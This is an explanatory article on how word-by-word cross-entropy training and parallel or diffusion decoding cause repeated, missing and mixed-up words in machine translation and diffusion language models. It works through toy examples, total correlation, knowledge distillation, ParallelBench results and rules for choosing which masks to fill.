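# Word-by-word cross-entropy training and repetitive or ungrammatical output in sequence generators

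## How text generators are trained and run one word at a time

A text generator is a program that produces written language, such as a translation, the rest of a paragraph or the answer to a question. Most current ones are neural networks. Developers train them on human text, adjusting the network to give a high probability to each word the human writer chose. They do this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, a penalty calculated one word at a time. This loss has a sound mathematical justification, but models trained with it sometimes repeat a word, leave one out, or repeat a phrase endlessly.

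Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, give two machine translations of a German sentence saying that some cancers are aggressive and others indolent, meaning slow to grow. A network that writes from left to right translated it as "There are cancers that are aggressive and others that are indolent." A related network that writes all its words at once produced "There are cancers cancer aggressive aggressive others are indindent." The last word looks like "indolent" with one fragment repeated and another missing.

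Left-to-right models can also repeat themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) gave a language model a passage ending in "We're going in." The model continued with "he said," and then wrote "We're going to crash" again and again.

### Two ways to build the probability of a sentence

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Welleck and colleagues used whole words, and their training corpus of Wikipedia articles contains about 260,000 different ones. To write each token, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an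 example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

Whole sentences are harder, because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, and no network can store a separate probability for each. It has to build the probability of a sentence out of probabilities for single tokens. Let X stand for the source (the sentence to translate, or the prompt to continue) and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the output tokens. A left-to-right model, also called autoregressive, multiplies as follows:

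P(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

The probability of an output sequence is a product in which each factor is the probability of a token given the source and all earlier tokens. The last factor is the probability of a special end token, which determines the sequence's length. This factorization is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, so it allows the choice of the ninth word to depend on the second.

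A parallel model, also called non-autoregressive, leaves the earlier tokens out. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, write its basic form like this:

P(Y | X) = p(T | X) × p₁(y₁ | X) × p₂(y₂ | X) × p₃(y₃ | X) × …

Here T is the length of the output, which a separate part of the model predicts, and pₜ is the distribution over tokens at position t given the source alone. The network can compute every position at the same time, and a system built on this idea cut the delay by an order of magnitude. But the token chosen at one position cannot depend on the tokens chosen at the others. Gu and colleagues, who built the system, compare this to a panel of human translators, each of whom supplies one word without knowing what the others have chosen.

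### The loss and teacher forcing

Training needs a reference, a text written by a human (or sometimes by another model) against which to score the predictions. For a single token, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference's token. In the toy example, if the writer did go on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Had the writer gone on with "that", it would be −ln 0.08, or 2.53. The unit, when the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat. Over a sentence the losses add up. For the left-to-right model:

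Loss = −[log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | y₁, X) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) + …]

and for the parallel model:

Loss = −[log p₁(y₁ | X) + log p₂(y₂ | X) + log p₃(y₃ | X) + …]

The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so both expressions equal the negative log-probability of the whole reference (given its length, for the parallel model). Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the probability of the training text, which is why the method is also called maximum likelihood training.

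In the left-to-right loss, both the token to be predicted and the tokens before it come from the reference text. Suppose the reference reads "So long and thanks for all", and the model, given "So long", puts most of its probability on "ago". The error adds to the loss, but the model still makes its next prediction from "So long and". This practice is called teacher forcing. It makes training fast because every context is known in advance, so the network can process all positions in a sentence together. When the trained model generates text, it has no reference, and each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

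A parallel model does not condition on earlier output tokens, so teacher forcing does not apply. In training, developers usually match the output length to the reference's and score each prediction against the reference token at the same position.

### Why the loss rewards spreading the probability

In most places in a text, more than one next word would do. Suppose that after a certain opening, human writers continue with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. The loss that a model can expect depends on how it divides its probability between the two:

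| Probability on A / on B | Loss when A comes | Loss when B comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.85 |

The model that puts most of its probability on A has a lower loss when A comes next, but its loss when B comes next is so high that its average loss is worse. If it put all of its probability on A, its average loss would be infinite. Hedging, or spreading probability over several plausible tokens, is therefore the right policy under cross-entropy.

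The average loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If A has true probability q and the model gives it p, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q, zero when they are equal and positive when p is above q. The same result holds for a vocabulary of any size. In the example, a loss of 0.67 nats remains even at p = q. This is the uncertainty of the text itself, which no model can remove without more information.

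Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define the term in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution from which the outcome really comes. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) extend this to whole texts in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. If a left-to-right model has every conditional probability right, the product of those probabilities is also right, so in principle only the true distribution over entire sentences minimizes the word-by-word loss.

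Bad text must therefore have another cause. The model's output form may be unable to represent the true distribution. The panel of translators has this problem, because training can find the best set of independent choices, but the words in a real sentence depend on one another. Another possible cause is imperfect learning, since developers have finite data and finite networks, and the proof concerns a minimum that no real model reaches. Even a model with good probabilities can produce poor text if the method for choosing words from them is bad.

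Welleck and colleagues argue that the likelihood objective itself is at fault, because it fits the entire distribution and gives no special weight to which token ranks first, although many methods of generating text use only the top-ranked tokens. They also object that it trains models only to predict the next token, not to produce a sequence. They accept that a good enough fit should lead to the correct next word. Their criticism concerns models that haven't reached that fit, so it doesn't contradict the mathematics.

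There is some evidence that the choice of loss affects the quality of generated text. Cross-entropy is popular partly because it depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, and it is essentially the only strictly proper scoring rule with this property. Other rules, such as the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, require the whole distribution, but computing them over one vocabulary at a time is feasible. When Shao, Meng and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with such rules and kept the other settings the same, the quality of the generated text improved substantially. All these losses are minimized by the same distribution, so if models trained on them generate different text, the difference must come from how each model falls short of that distribution.

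### Turning probabilities into text

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into words. In a basic parallel model, taking the most probable token at each position gives the most probable sentence of that length. In a left-to-right model, each choice changes all the later probabilities, so this method can fail, and no known efficient algorithm finds the most probable sentence. Greedy decoding simply takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. It suits translation, where the source leaves little freedom. In freer writing, Jurafsky and Martin note, greedy text tends to be generic and often quite repetitive, and most large language models instead use sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability.

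Pure sampling picks an odd token fairly often, because each one is improbable but the vocabulary holds so many of them. Practitioners therefore limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling allows only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Practitioners also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy example, "all" has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

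Models can still repeat themselves when their words are sampled at random. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 models with a temperature of 0.7, top-k of 64 and top-p of 0.95. When they asked the smallest of the four models to list the 88 constellations, seven of eight runs ended in a repetition loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same phrase or entry. In one of these lists, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans", with the numbering intact.

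### Three measures

Researchers rely on automatic scores to compare models, and three of them matter most for this failure.

BLEU (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) measures how closely a translation matches one or more references. It calculates what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference, counting each no more often than it appears there. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores originally ran from 0 to 1, but researchers now usually multiply them by 100. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the output is "the the the the the the the", two of the output's seven words count as matches but none of its pairs do, so it scores zero.

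The cancer translation shows why the longer runs matter. Its reference is "There are aggressive cancers and others that are indolent." The broken output matches six of its nine words, but only one of its eight pairs and no triple. The left-to-right translation shares the whole run "and others that are indolent". BLEU also gives lower scores to good translations that use other wording, so it is meaningful only as an average over many sentences. A score of 100 is not a realistic target, since Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator at about 35 against four references and 26 against two.

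Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A model that always divides its probability equally among four words, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 4. In the example of A and B, the accurate probabilities give 1.96 and the overconfident ones 2.68. The language model that repeated "We're going to crash" had a perplexity of 25.64 on unseen Wikipedia text, comparable to the best systems of its day. A model can repeat itself and still have a good perplexity because perplexity measures how well it predicts the next token of a human text given the human's preceding words, not its own.

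Welleck and colleagues measured repetition with seq-rep-4, the share of four-token runs in an output that duplicate an earlier one. The text "we are going down we are going down we are going down" contains nine four-token runs, of which four are distinct, so it scores 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. In their test, human text scored 0.006 on average, and the model's greedy continuations scored 0.442. The measure is good at catching loops but misses smaller errors. For example, "There are cancers cancer aggressive aggressive others are indindent" scores 0 because it has no repeated run of four tokens.

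## Why models that write all words at once repeat some and drop others

Developers built parallel translation models for speed. A left-to-right model runs its output network once for each token, and each run has to wait for the one before it, so the delay grows in proportion to the length of the sentence. A parallel model needs only one run for a sentence of any length. When Gu and colleagues timed both kinds on the same graphics processor, the left-to-right model took 607 milliseconds per sentence with beam search and 408 with greedy decoding, while the parallel model took 39.

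Part of that advantage came from a slow baseline. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation: A Call for Clarity*, compared parallel models with a left-to-right model redesigned for speed. Most of its layers are in the part that reads the source, which runs once per sentence, and only two are in the part that runs for every token. The parallel models were about seven times as fast as this model on a graphics processor and 2.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor.

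Writing all words at once is faster but lowers output quality. Gu and colleagues' parallel model scored two to five BLEU points below its left-to-right counterpart, and repeated words were among its most visible errors.

### Mixing good translations

"Thank you" has several correct German translations, including "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank". Suppose human translators use each of these two half the time. A parallel model that has learned this perfectly gives "Danke" and "Vielen" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "schön" and "Dank" 0.5 each in the second. Because the model chooses the two words independently, "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön" each have a probability of 0.25, the same as the correct phrases. Any model that chooses the words independently and allows both correct phrases must also allow both wrong ones. Gu and colleagues, who devised the example, named this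 the multimodality problem. Each acceptable translation is a mode, or peak, in the probability distribution.

The same mixing explains both repeated and missing words. Ran, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recover from Multi-Modality Errors for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, give a German sentence with two good English translations, which begin as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
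|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | there | are | lots | of | farmers | doing |
| Version B | there | are | a | lot | of | farmers |

The word "of" comes fourth in version A and fifth in version B. If the model follows version A through the fourth word and version B after that, it writes "there are lots of of farmers". If it starts with B and switches to A at the same point, it omits "of" and writes "there are a lot farmers".

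A single output can contain both errors. Gu and colleagues' parallel model translated "I see wheelchairs bought and sold like used cars" as "ich sehe, dass Stühle Stühle und verkauft wie Autos verkauft", roughly "I see that chairs chairs and sold like cars sold". Two words appear twice and "bought" is missing. The left-to-right model also mistranslated "bought and sold" as "sold and sold", but repeated words were most common in the parallel output.

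### Three translations, 36 outputs

A slightly longer example shows how quickly the mixtures crowd out the correct sentences. Suppose a source sentence has exactly three translations: "I must get up now" with probability 0.4, "I have to get up" with 0.3, and "I shall now get up" with 0.3. All are five words long. The correct probabilities at each position are then:

| Position | Words and probabilities |
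|---|---|
| 1 | I 1.0 |
| 2 | must 0.4, have 0.3, shall 0.3 |
| 3 | get 0.4, to 0.3, now 0.3 |
| 4 | get 0.6, up 0.4 |
| 5 | up 0.6, now 0.4 |

"Get" has a probability of 0.6 in the fourth position and "up" has 0.6 in the fifth, because two of the three translations have them there. "Get" is also the most probable word in the third position, because of "I must get up now". A model that picks the most probable word in each position therefore writes "I must get get up". This sentence has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.0576, which makes it the most likely output.

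The table allows 36 different sentences. "I must get up now", the translation that humans prefer, has a probability of only 0.0256, and the other two correct translations have 0.0324 each, for a total of 9%. Two of the mixtures are also good English ("I must now get up" and "I shall get up now"), which raises the acceptable share to about 15%. "Get get" occurs with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and so does "up up". The two repeats can't both occur, because the fourth position holds only one word, so 48% of outputs contain an immediate repeat.

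A left-to-right model with equally good probabilities makes none of these errors, because once it has written "I must", the only possible continuation is "get up now".

### What more training cannot remove

Each term in a parallel model's loss depends only on the probabilities at one position, so training can minimize the terms separately. Because cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, each term is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true word frequencies at that position, which are the numbers in the table above.

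What remains at that minimum is the entropy of each position, meaning the average loss of a model whose probabilities are exactly right. Write H(yₜ | X) for the entropy of position t and H(Y | X) for the entropy of the whole sentence. The best parallel model has an average loss of H(y₁ | X) + H(y₂ | X) + …, whereas a model that could represent the true distribution over sentences would have a loss of H(Y | X). The difference is

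C = H(y₁ | X) + H(y₂ | X) + H(y₃ | X) + … − H(Y | X)

Statisticians call C the total correlation (here conditional on the source). It is zero if the positions are independent and positive otherwise. In the example, the five positions have entropies of 0, 1.09, 1.09, 0.67 and 0.67 nats, which add up to 3.52. The choice among three sentences has an entropy of 1.09 nats, so C is 3.52 − 1.09 = 2.43 nats.

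Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* that the gap between any parallel model of this form and the true distribution is at least C. More data, a larger network or longer training can at best reduce the gap to C. A model that reaches this limit has learned the correct word probabilities for each position, but nothing about how the words in different positions depend on each other.

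Uncertainty causes errors only when word choices have to agree with one another. If the three translations were "I must get up now", "I must get up soon" and "I must get up today", only the last word would be uncertain, so C would be zero and every output would be a correct sentence.

The loss can also be lower for a model that writes worse text. A second parallel model for the original example could give a probability of 0.9 to each of the last four words of "I must get up now" and divide the remainder equally among the other words in the table. Taking the most probable word at each position would then always produce a correct sentence. But this model's average loss is 6.53 nats, against 3.52 for the model that writes "I must get get up", because its loss is so high whenever the reference is one of the other two translations. Further cross-entropy training would therefore turn the second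 model into the one that repeats "get".

Huang and colleagues found in a real system that a parallel model's loss can improve without its text improving. They continued training one partly trained English–German model in two ways for 10,000 steps. Training with cross-entropy on human translations raised the likelihood of unseen human translations but lowered the BLEU score. A method that simplified the training task raised BLEU, even though the model's perplexity ended up about ten times that of the cross-entropy version.

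They also checked whether total correlation predicts how much quality a parallel model loses. They estimated C for two standard translation benchmarks, WMT14 English–German and WMT16 English–Romanian, and for two artificial datasets they built to have weaker links between words. The true distribution of translations is unknown, so they used a substitute for entropy, measured in bits. The results for the datasets can be compared with each other but not with the 2.43 nats of the toy example.

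| Dataset | Estimated C (bits) | BLEU, left-to-right | BLEU, parallel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.50 | 27.11 | 11.79 | 15.32 |
| English–Romanian | 2.20 | 33.70 | 23.72 | 9.98 |
| Artificial B | 1.51 | 20.97 | 15.31 | 5.66 |
| Artificial A | 0.92 | 26.96 | 26.61 | 0.35 |

The gap shrinks as C decreases and almost disappears on the last dataset. There are only four datasets, and a BLEU point does not mean quite the same thing on each, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction. It also rules out the explanation that parallel networks are too weak to translate.

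### Good translations in the wrong position

Translations of the same sentence can differ in their words, such as "must" or "shall", or in their word order, such as where "now" goes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Syntactic Multi-Modality in Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, call the first kind of variation lexical and the second syntactic. They also count optional words as syntactic variation, since adding or omitting one shifts everything after it.

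Shifts are a particular problem for cross-entropy in a parallel model, because the loss gives no credit for the right word one place too early or too late. Shao and colleagues illustrate the result with the output "I have to get up and start working". Suppose the reference is "I must get up and start working now":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
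| Reference | I | must | get | up | and | start | working | now |
| Output | I | have | to | get | up | and | start | working |
| After further training | I | have | to | up | up | start | start | working |

The output is a good translation, but "have to" takes up one more position than "must", so the loss counts every word after the first as wrong. Training then pushes the fourth word towards "up" and the sixth towards "start", while "up" and "start" may also stay in their original positions. The new output matches the reference in three positions instead of one, but it is ungrammatical. Researchers call this overcorrection. It weakens the link between the loss and translation quality, because a fluent sentence whose words are shifted can receive a larger penalty than a broken one.

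Teacher forcing protects left-to-right models from this error. A left-to-right model is given the reference's first two words, "I must", when it predicts the third, so it can continue that version. A parallel model has to predict the third word without being given whether the reference began with "I must" or "I have to".

Overcorrection and mixing lead to the same minimum of the loss. Across many training sentences, a word such as "up" will sometimes be fourth and sometimes fifth, and the model reduces its expected loss by giving the word some probability in both places. Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Aligned Cross Entropy for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*. Their model had learned to fill in hidden words of a reference, and it translated by filling in all the words in one run. In sentences of more than 30 tokens, each word that the model wrote also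 had an average probability of about 0.14 in the positions immediately before and after, almost a third of its probability in its own position. In sentences of fewer than ten tokens, the probability fell off sharply on either side. A word with high probability in two neighboring positions can easily be the most probable word in both, and the model then writes it twice.

### How often it happens

On the WMT14 benchmark, 16.72% of tokens in this model's English-to-German translations were repeats, as were 12.31% in its German-to-English translations. Song, Kim and Yoon (2021), in *AligNART*, give the corresponding figures for the human references as 0.04% and 0.03%. The measure seems to count only immediate repeats, since words such as "the" recur in many ordinary sentences and would otherwise make the human rates higher.

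The rates of 16.72% and 12.31% understate the problem because Ghazvininejad and colleagues had already simplified the training data with the remedy described below. Song and colleagues trained a parallel model directly on human translations and found repetition rates of 33.94% and 27.78%.

Ran and colleagues counted missing words as well as repeated ones, on a smaller English–German dataset. They treated a token as repeated if it also appeared among the nine tokens before it, and as missing if the reference contained it more often than the output did. The parallel model's share of repeated tokens was 50% higher than a left-to-right model's, and its share of missing tokens was 9% higher. The gap in repeated tokens is smaller than in the other studies because the wider window includes many legitimate repeats, which both models produce.

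The problem is worse in longer sentences. Ghazvininejad and colleagues found that the BLEU score of their English–German model fell from 21.69 for sentences of 10 to 19 tokens to 11.62 for those of 50 or more. Length alone does not explain the drop, because the same network scored between 20 and 25 at every length when trained with a loss that tolerates shifts. A longer sentence has more places where the output can become misaligned with the reference, and at each of them the model spreads probability over neighboring positions, which makes a repeat more likely.

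### Training on a teacher's translations

Gu and colleagues first tried to narrow the choice by having the model predict how many German words each English word would produce. This settles much of a sentence's layout, but it can't separate "Danke schön" from "Vielen Dank", because both use two words for "Thank" and none for "you". They therefore also changed the training data, with a method called sequence-level knowledge distillation. It has three steps:

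1. Train an ordinary left-to-right model, the teacher, on human translations.
2. Let the teacher translate every source sentence in the training set, with greedy decoding or beam search.
3. Train the parallel model, the student, on the teacher's translations in place of the human ones.

The student still trains with cross-entropy, but it has fewer alternatives to mix. In the example with three translations, a perfect teacher using beam search would always write "I must get up now". Each position would then have one possible word, C would be zero, and the student would learn the sentence without error. Real teachers are less consistent because small differences between source sentences can change their choices.

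In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) tested this explanation by making the alternatives easy to see. They paired each English sentence with its German, Spanish and French translations and gave the models no sign of which language to use. The left-to-right model generally wrote each sentence in a single language, while the parallel model mixed words from several. When they trained a new parallel model on the left-to-right model's output, it mostly kept to one language per sentence. Choosing one of the three human translations at random for each source sentence also helped, but less, probably because the left-to-right model's translations were more systematic and so easier to learn.

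They also measured the variety of the translations as the entropy of the target words that correspond to each source word, averaged over source words. The full three-language dataset scored 3.67, the randomly reduced one 3.30 and the teacher's output 2.64. Even the human translations into any single language were more varied than the teacher's output, scoring between 2.81 and 3.12. Huang and colleagues object that this measure captures uncertainty in general, and that a dataset with many independent choices would score high without being hard for a parallel model. This objection limits the measure's use as a measure of difficulty, but the language-mixing experiment does not depend on it.

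Distillation simplifies word order as well as vocabulary. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, found that distillation halved the variety of word choices in German–English data, from 0.36 to 0.18 on a similar entropy measure, and brought the word order of the translations closer to that of the source. In an English–German test, they rearranged the source words to match the order of the reference. Distillation raised BLEU from 24.2 to 26.6 on the normal data but lowered it from 30.0 to 29.4 on the rearranged data. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from simplifying word order, at least for this language pair.

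The gains are large. On English–German, Huang and colleagues' plain parallel model rose from 11.79 BLEU to 20.87. Song and colleagues measured repetition as well:

| Direction | Training data | BLEU | Repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Human translations | 8.5 | 33.94% |
| English to German | Teacher's translations | 18.9 | 11.83% |
| German to English | Human translations | 13.3 | 27.78% |
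| German to English | Teacher's translations | 23.4 | 9.09% |

Distillation removed about two thirds of the repeats, but roughly one token in ten was still a repeat, hundreds of times the human rate. Researchers therefore looked for losses that do not require tokens to be in exact positions.

Gu and colleagues considered the teacher's translations lower in quality than the human originals, but the teacher's are closer to what people typically write. Huang and colleagues compared both with ten additional human translations of each test sentence and found that the teacher's version resembled them more, on average, than the original reference did. One human translator may make an unusual choice, while a teacher trained on millions of sentences tends towards common choices. This helps the BLEU score, but Huang and colleagues also used BLEU to measure resemblance, so their finding does not show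 that the teacher translates better than people do.

The preference for common choices is harmful when the right word is rare. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Lexical Choice in Non-Autoregressive Translation*, found that the teacher's mistakes on infrequent words pass to the student. Distillation may also make the student overconfident. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it raised one model's average confidence in its tokens from 74.2% to 86.5%, while accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 65.1%. A second model had been underconfident, and distillation brought its confidence and accuracy closer together.

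Distillation also requires developers to train a good left-to-right model and translate the entire training set with it before they can train the parallel one. Schmidt and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle for anyone without a lot of computing power. Even with distillation and newer losses, their best parallel model only matched the best left-to-right model's BLEU score from German to English, and human raters still preferred the left-to-right translations in both directions.

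## The same fault in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models write a text in several passes and can fill in many tokens in each, which places them between left-to-right models and parallel translation models. Their main attraction is speed. The company Inception released a commercial one, Mercury 3, in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times as many as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two rival models built for speed. Mercury 3 also outperforms both across a range of benchmarks.

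The evidence on other diffusion models is less favorable. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 58 benchmarks. The largest, from the LLaDA 2.0 family, has 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The diffusion models trailed left-to-right models of similar size, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to writing several tokens at once. Those that came close usually lost much of their speed. OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, for example, generated text in blocks of four tokens but filled in only one token per run.

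### Hiding tokens and filling them in

Diffusion began as a method for generating images, in which a network learns to remove noise from a picture. For text, the usual noise is a mask, a special symbol that hides a token. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, describe the standard training procedure:

1. Take a text from the training data and choose a masking rate at random.
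2. Replace each token with a mask, with a probability equal to that rate.
3. Have the network read the partly hidden text, including the words after each mask, and predict the original token at every mask.
4. Adjust the network to give those original tokens a higher probability.

The penalty in the last step is cross-entropy. Hersche, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, give a general form of the loss. If developers choose the masking rate r evenly between 0 and 1, it becomes

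Loss = −(1/r) × [sum of log p(yᵢ | visible tokens) over the masked positions i]

Dividing by r compensates for having fewer terms when few tokens are masked. As in the parallel translation models, each term measures the prediction at one position, so no term measures whether the predictions at two masked positions fit together.

To generate text, the model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. The network predicts a distribution over tokens for every mask, and the decoding program fills some of them, often with the most probable token. The network then runs again with the new tokens visible, and the cycle repeats until no masks remain. Among open models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) first fills the masks where the top token has the highest probability, while Dream (7 billion) first fills those where the distribution has the lowest entropy. In most masked models, a token is final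 once it is filled in.

### What goes wrong when two masks are filled together

Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, prompted a model with the statement that the answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars, followed by two masks. When the model predicted both words at once, the most probable combination was "Harry Wars". When it filled one mask and then predicted the other, it wrote "Harry Potter".

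Suppose a model had learned that the answer is "Harry Potter" with probability p and "Star Wars" otherwise. Choosing the words independently would produce "Harry Wars" with probability p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25% but never exceeds the probability of the likelier title. For "Harry Wars" to be the most likely output, the model must also have slightly wrong probabilities, favoring "Harry" in the first position and "Wars" in the second. Filling one mask at a time corrects for this, because "Wars" becomes improbable once "Harry" is visible.

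Filling one mask at a time avoids the independence error whatever the order, because the chain rule of probability holds for any order. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *ParallelBench*, that the smallest possible gap between the model and the true distribution is the sum, over all steps, of the total correlation among the tokens filled in that step, given those already visible. Every term is zero when each step fills one token, and when a single step fills them all, the sum is the limit that Huang and colleagues found for parallel translation.

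Duplicates arise as they did in the earlier example of three translations, where "get" was the most probable word in both the third and fourth positions. A program that fills both masks at once with their most probable words writes "get get". If it fills the fourth mask with "get" first, only "I have to get up" and "I shall now get up" remain possible, so the third word must be "to" or "now". *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Zoabi, Ringel and colleagues, 2026) identifies repeated words as a common failure when neighboring masks are filled together, because their predictions are often similar.

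### ParallelBench

Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench to measure this loss of quality. It has 17 tasks, most of them easy for people. In ten, the model must copy, reverse, shuffle or edit a list of customers waiting in line. Five involve writing, such as summarizing a conversation or making a sentence from four given words. The last two are small puzzles with numbers or symbols.

The tasks differ in how much the output tokens depend on one another. Reversing a list has one right answer, so a perfect model could write every name at once. A shuffled list has many right answers, but each name can appear only once. If every order is equally likely and each name is one token, the chance of a valid list is:

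| Names in the list | One per step | Two per step | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 31.3% | 1.5% |

LLaDA 1.5 followed this pattern on lists of three to six names. As the number of tokens per step rose, its accuracy at shuffling fell from nearly perfect to zero, while its accuracy at copying stayed nearly perfect. When the model had to replace a customer at a stated position, its accuracy was below 50% even at one token per step, and generating more tokens per step lowered it only a little further. When it had to replace a customer chosen at random, its accuracy was high at one token per step but fell rapidly with more.

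After Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5 on each task, it replaced the customer at a stated position almost perfectly at any speed, but it still did worse at shuffling and random replacement when it filled in several tokens at once.

They also compared diffusion models with left-to-right ones, using lists of 15 names. The open diffusion models filled two tokens per step, while Mercury, an early version from 2025, used its own settings. These are some of the scores, in percent:

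| Model | Reverse | Shuffle | Grammar, sentence from unrelated words | Latin square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 (diffusion) | 99 | 18 | 72 | 35 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 91 | 87 | 56 | 35 |
| Mercury (diffusion) | 100 | 92 | 99 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (left-to-right) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 24 |
| Qwen3 4B (left-to-right) | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (left-to-right) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

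A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, so the task has many solutions and the cells depend strongly on each other. Llama's low score on it shows that models also fail for other reasons, so comparing models is less informative than testing one model at several speeds. Dream's high score at shuffling may mean that it produces some rearrangements more often than others, since a model that always produced the same one would have no alternatives to mix.

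The errors in ordinary prose resemble those of parallel translation. When it filled two tokens per step, LLaDA 1.5 wrote "she drinks drinks after dinner" in a summary and "across the the old bridge" in another task. It also wrote "an disrespectful student". In one shuffled list, it swapped the surnames of Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez.

Accuracy on standard benchmarks can also drop sharply. Kawamura and colleagues tested LLaDA-2.0 mini, a smaller relative of the 100-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 89.6% of them when generating two tokens per step, 83.1% at four and 49.8% at eight.

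### Choosing which masks to fill

The simplest remedies change only the order in which tokens are written and need no training. One remedy is to fill, at each step, every mask whose top token has a probability above a set threshold, or only the mask with the highest such probability if none qualifies. The number of tokens filled per step therefore varies with the text. In Kang and colleagues' tests, this balanced speed and accuracy better than filling a fixed number.

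This is because, if each of k tokens is correct with probability at least 1 − e, all of them are correct together with probability at least 1 − ke. Two tokens at 0.99 are therefore safe to choose together, since both are correct with probability at least 0.98. But for ten tokens at 0.9 this lower bound is zero, and the random replacement task shows that this worst case can happen. When one of ten customers must be replaced at random, each has a 90% chance of staying, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 would keep all ten and always be wrong.

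Kang and colleagues found no threshold that suited every task. To estimate what a better rule could achieve, they chose the best threshold for each example after the fact, which was much faster at similar accuracy. A real program does not have the information to make that choice while generating text.

Zoabi and colleagues' rule also considers how masks interact. Each mask i starts with a score cᵢ, the logarithm of the ratio between its two highest token probabilities. The program then calculates a value qᵢ between 0 and 1 for each mask:

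qᵢ = σ(cᵢ − sum over other masks j of Dᵢⱼ qⱼ)

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and Dᵢⱼ is high when masks i and j have similar predictions. A mask is therefore less likely to be filled if a similar one is also about to be filled. After two rounds of this calculation, the program fills the masks whose values exceed a threshold.

They compared the rule with several others that need no training. On GSM8K with LLaDA 1.5, the results were:

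| Rule for choosing masks | Accuracy | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 81.8% | 1.0 |
| KLASS (a stricter test of confidence) | 79.4% | 2.4 |
| LocalLeap (relaxes the test near confident tokens) | 80.4% | 4.4 |
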